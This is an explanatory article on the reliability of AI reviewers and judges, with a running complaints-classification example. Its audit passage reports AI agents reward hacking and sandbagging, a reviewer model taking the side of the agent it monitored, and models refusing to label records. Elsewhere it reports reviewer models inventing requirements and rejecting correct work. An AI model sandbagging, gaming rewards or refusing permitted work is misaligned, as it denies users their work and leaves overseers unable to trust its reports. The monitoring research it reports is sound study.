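The complaints department could copy this arrangement. A second model that sees only the complaint and the codebook would classify each item, and staff would examine the disagreements. This would catch the charger complaint only if the second model didn't also treat it as a refund request.

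### Replacing part of the judgment with a mechanical check

A program can sometimes do part of a reviewer's job. Mathematicians use AI to translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the translated statement, but it can't check whether the translation matches the original theorem. Developers usually use a language model for that.

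*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines language models with two mechanical checks. GPT-5.5 compares each Lean statement with the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro also translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and GPT-5.5 compares that translation with the original. A numerical check calculates both sides of a formula at sample points. A vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. Failing any of these checks blocks automatic acceptance.

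They compared the full method with a single GPT-5.5 judge on three collections of statements, including one of their own that contains deliberate errors.

| Collection | Wrong statements accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong statements accepted, full method | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own (FLMF) | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 | 17.6% | 45.1% |
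| Beyond Compilation | 10 of 106 | 3 of 106 | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 26 of 204 | 14 of 204 | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The full method accepted fewer wrong statements but flagged many more correct ones. Mei and Douglas made it strict on purpose, and an AI agent resolves the simple cases before experts review the rest. Some apparent false rejects also come from mistakes in the datasets. When experts reviewed the flagged statements from Beyond Compilation, they found 61 defects in statements that the dataset had labeled correct, and 35 false alarms.

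The numerical check was particularly precise there. It flagged 41 statements that the dataset had labeled correct, and experts found a real defect in every one. In one, the theorem bounded a certain error by a constant times |z|². For the function e^z, the error can equal |z|, which exceeds any constant times |z|² once z is small enough. The Lean version faithfully translated this false theorem, so every language-model judge in the comparison accepted it.

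Mechanical checks work only where there is something to calculate. The numerical check can't handle definitions or infinite sums, and it can miss an error that occurs at a few isolated points. On ProofNet, the two mechanical checks added only five flags to the 203 that the language models had raised, so most of the improvement there came from the extra language-model check.

For complaints, a program could use the order number to look up whether the company has recalled the product. This would catch a recalled charger even if the customer wrote only "please refund me", but it would not help with a charger that the company hasn't recalled yet.

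### Do more reviewers help?

If five reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. Reviewers that make the same mistakes add much less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe this with a model in which every item has its own chance q of getting a correct vote:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

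When five votes are each 90% accurate and their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.7, the majority is right only 90.5% of the time, because most items are either easy for all five or hard for all five.

The correlations they measured were about that high or higher. They repeatedly sampled votes from the same model on LLMBar, a difficult test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three, and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

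Having reviewers debate changed the results more. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated a much stronger judge, the final decision was up to 31.7 percentage points more accurate than after the first round. But the software counted any first-round reply it couldn't read as a vote for answer A, and it saved only the verdicts, not the models' full replies. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the change came from debate and how much from the way the software handled unreadable replies.

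A larger study, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026), compared reviews by panels of up to eight models from different families with existing human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. Together, the eight models were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and even their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

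The models agreed more after reading the authors' replies and discussing the papers, but these later stages of review did not correct their shared errors. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Shared errors in the reviews can also carry over to the final decision. Nine AI models took the role of deciding which papers to accept. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they had human reviews. The study measures agreement with people, who also make mistakes, and its main count of missed weaknesses gives no credit for valid points that only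 the models raised.

Using models from different developers is better than asking one model repeatedly, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot the models shared.

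Extra reviewers can be more useful for raising concerns than for voting. If only one of five reviewers mentions that the charger burned a table, a majority vote discards the point. The company could instead have a person review any complaint that reports a specific hazard, although this would add false alarms.

### A reviewer that approved every candidate

Acharya and colleagues built a system that decides which results of a scientific analysis to release. They tested it on two workflows, one that summarizes a published table of genetics results and one that simulates an epidemic. Each produces two results. The test set had 60 cases, and most contained a fault the researchers had introduced.

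In some versions of the system, a language model reviewed each result before release. The three models used as reviewers approved all 846 results they reviewed, including 132 that were invalid. They agreed with the correct verdict 84.4% of the time, but only because 84.4% of the results were valid. Their agreement was no better than chance (Cohen's κ = 0).

The design made this outcome nearly certain, because the system consulted the reviewer only about results with no failed checks or open problems, and the reviewer was instructed to approve those results. Under an earlier version of the instructions, the reviewer had answered "uncertain" whenever optional checks had not run, so one version of the system, which never ran them, released nothing. The researchers then changed the instructions so that a missing optional check was no longer a reason to withhold approval. All 132 invalid approvals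 came from the version that ran no optional checks.

The reviewer could reject a result if the evidence was contradictory, but the evidence that would have exposed the faults was missing. Acharya and colleagues say that the approval rate reflects the structure of the system rather than the quality of the models. A complaint reviewer would be in the same position if it were instructed to approve any output with no missing fields, and a program had already removed every output with a missing field.

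### Requiring evidence before release

Running the missing checks made a large difference. This table compares versions of the system without a language model, each of which had to produce 120 results.

| When the system ran optional checks | Valid results released | Invalid results released | Optional checks run | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if a required check came close to failing | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
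| For every result | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| When a risk estimate called for it | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
| At random, about as often as with the risk estimate | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

Checking every result more than doubled the cost but eliminated invalid releases. It also produced more valid results, because the system could repair the faults it found. Using a risk estimate to choose which results to check avoided 31% of the optional checks but produced 12 fewer valid results. The estimate may not have been much better than choosing at random, since the two differed by only three invalid releases, which could be due to chance.

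A fuller record of where each result came from did not reliably help. One risk model used only information about the result itself, while another also used the history of its inputs. Including that history raised the number of valid releases for the genetics table from 2 to 51 out of 60, but for the epidemic simulation each model made 49. Neither model released anything invalid. The gain for the genetics table seems to come from one situation, in which the simpler model rated a result too risky when no further check was available.

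The same team designed the faults and the checks, and the checks raised no false alarms in development, so checks on real work will probably be less reliable. The researchers also waited until they had seen the main results to add the versions that checked every result or chose results at random. Still, the comparison suggests what kind of evidence is worth collecting. The optional checks tested the results directly, while the history was useful only when the system could act on it. In the earlier customer-service study, giving a strong judge the airline's policy document even led it to reject most of the correct runs.

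### Stricter reviewers reject more correct work

The most thorough measurements of review strictness come from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Both modules in a pair were written to the same specification, but one works and the other has a bug, as simulation confirmed. Twelve models judged each module separately, without running it.

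Together, the models missed 59 bugs and rejected 325 correct modules. The table shows six of the models. Its last column applies their false-reject rates to the invented complaints department, where 850 of 1,000 labels are correct.

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Correct labels rejected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 45 |
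| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 350 |

At these rates, GPT-4.1 would catch two or three more of the 150 wrong labels than Claude Haiku 5.5 but reject 485 more correct ones. A company that looked only at missed errors would still prefer GPT-4.1. Mahmud warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms will start ignoring the reviewer. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others added requirements that were not in the specification.

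The problem also occurs in software. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI judges underestimated the correctness of human-written Java and Python code.

A reviewer can reject a lot of work and still miss serious errors. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun added a serious flaw to each article, the models found it in only 17.0% to 60.5% of cases. Some of the harsh reviews may have been justified, since published articles can still need work, but that doesn't explain why the models missed so many of the added flaws.

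#### Synthetic faults can distort the measurement

Seeded faults are convenient for measuring a reviewer, but they may be too easy to find. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, from code that an AI had written, and a synthetic one, made by changing a single operator in correct code. Across twelve models, and so 504 checks of each kind, the real bug was missed 28 times and the synthetic one 9 times. This may be because a changed operator stands out, while a mistake by the AI that wrote the code is part of code that looks right as a whole.

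Supposed faults can also turn out to be correct. Six modules in the original set of 120 failed their tests only because of how the simulator worked. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses, so Mahmud removed them from the main results. When the complaints department tests its reviewer, it should include real mistakes from past complaints along with relabeled ones, and staff should confirm that each label is wrong.

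#### Reasoning before the verdict

A simple change to the instructions can prevent some false rejects. Mahmud's standard instructions asked for the verdict first and the reason second. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Asking for the reason first and for a step-by-step analysis raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejects. The order mattered more than the request for analysis, since moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for analysis after the verdict lowered it by 1 point.

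Giving the verdict first made judges accept too much in the study of judges' critiques mentioned earlier, but reject too much here. An early verdict seems to commit a model to whichever error it already tends to make. A company should test both orders on its own items and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

Taking the majority verdict from five samples of the same model did not help, because the five verdicts were identical on 93% to 94% of modules. A majority vote of three models from different developers did about as well as the best single model.

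#### High detection can still produce mostly false alarms

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, studied AI reviewers that look for misconduct in records of AI agents' work. People had labeled the records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the innocent records, the best reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

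An 80% detection rate is good, but misconduct may be rare in ordinary use. If 1,000 of 100,000 records contained sandbagging, the reviewer would find 800 of them and also flag 4,950 records without it, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Hall and Thompson conclude that the reviewers they tested are not suitable where a company has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, since that doesn't require finding every case.

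They also report two practical problems. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the records. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. METR spent about $400,000 on AI models for that investigation, which covered about 1,300 records, many of them extremely long.

### When a false reject damages correct work

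A false reject does little harm if a person checks the label and restores it. It can do more harm if the item goes back to the classifier, which may change a correct label because the reviewer objected. In the earlier examples, GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted a grader's mistaken objection to a correct drug dose every time, and the verifier in the disaster-planning study spoiled nearly twice as many choices as it fixed.

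Let f be the share of rejected wrong labels that the classifier fixes, and d the share of rejected correct labels that it spoils. Sending rejected items back improves the labels only if

f · e(1 − a) > d · (1 − e)r

If the complaint reviewer had GPT-5.4's error rates from the hardware test, it would reject 145 of the 150 wrong labels and 246 correct ones. If the classifier then fixed 60% of the rejected wrong labels and spoiled 30% of the rejected correct ones, it would correct 87 errors and create 74 new ones. Redoing 391 labels would reduce the number of wrong ones only from 150 to 137. If the classifier spoiled more than about 35% of the rejected correct labels, the review would make the results worse.

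The classifier should therefore be able to defend its label. The company could require the reviewer to cite the passage and the codebook rule behind each objection. It could then send the complaint to a person if the classifier still disagrees. It can measure d by rejecting some labels that staff have confirmed and counting how many the classifier changes.

### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

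How strict a review should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Acharya and colleagues derive a threshold from two costs. λ_W is the cost of leaving someone without a valid result, and λ_I is the additional harm done by releasing an invalid one. Withholding a result costs λ_W. Releasing a result that has a probability p of being invalid costs (λ_I + λ_W)p on average, because an invalid result does harm and also leaves the user without a valid one. Release is therefore the cheaper choice when

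p < λ_W / (λ_I + λ_W)

They set λ_I at five times λ_W, so their system released a result only if its estimated risk was below one in six.

The rule is simpler for complaints, where a person can determine the correct label. If a staff check costs h dollars and a wrong label costs C dollars, the company should skip the check only when p, the probability that the label is wrong, is below h/C. If a check costs $4 and sending an ordinary complaint to the wrong department costs $40, the threshold is 10%. If a missed fire hazard costs $10,000 on average, the threshold is 0.04%, so staff should check nearly every complaint that might involve a hazard.

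The same arithmetic shows whether another automated check is worth buying. Suppose 13.9% of the ordinary labels that pass the original rubric are wrong. That is above the 10% threshold, so staff should check all of them at $4 each. The company could first add a blind relabelling step at 10 cents per label. Suppose the new label differs from the original for 70% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. When the two labels match, the risk of error is 5.1%, which is below the threshold, so the complaint can pass. Staff then check only the 18% of complaints where the labels differ, and the average cost, including the errors that still get through, falls from $4 to about $2.50.

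If the second model shares most of the classifier's mistakes and disagrees with only 20% of the wrong labels, the risk after a match is 12.5%, which is still above the threshold. Staff would have to check those labels anyway, so the extra step would add to the cost without changing any decision.

These calculations require a realistic estimate of p. The classifier's own confidence is too unreliable to use, since the classifier gave its wrong label on the charger complaint a confidence of 0.92. Acharya and colleagues called their risk estimate a probability only after testing it on separate cases. The complaints department can group its complaints, for example by product and by whether the two models agree, and have staff relabel a random sample from each group. The share of wrong labels in each sample is the estimate of p for that group. Groups with a very low threshold need large samples,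 because 100 labels without an error can't show that the risk is below 0.04%.

### When to send a case to a person

A complaint should go to a person when its risk is above the threshold or when the models have no sound basis for a decision. Ye and colleagues let their model answer that a score could not be computed, and set aside questions on which copies of the model disagreed. The complaint reviewer should similarly be able to report that a photograph is missing or that the codebook doesn't cover the case. If it can only answer "pass" or "reject", it has to guess in such cases, and nobody can tell those guesses from its other verdicts.

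Because models can share an error, staff should also keep relabelling a small random sample of the complaints on which every reviewer agreed.

If more cases qualify than staff can handle, the company should rank them by expected cost, p × C, rather than by p alone. An ordinary complaint with a 30% chance of a wrong label has an expected cost of $12. A possible hazard with a 1% chance of a wrong label has an expected cost of $100, so it should come first.

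A person also needs the authority to overrule the audit. In Mei and Douglas's system, an expert, but not an AI agent, can approve a theorem that failed a check, for example because the source contains a misprint. The complaints department could let staff approve "billing" for a customer whose burn the safety team has already dealt with. It should record the reason each time, since repeated exceptions of the same kind suggest a criterion needs to change.
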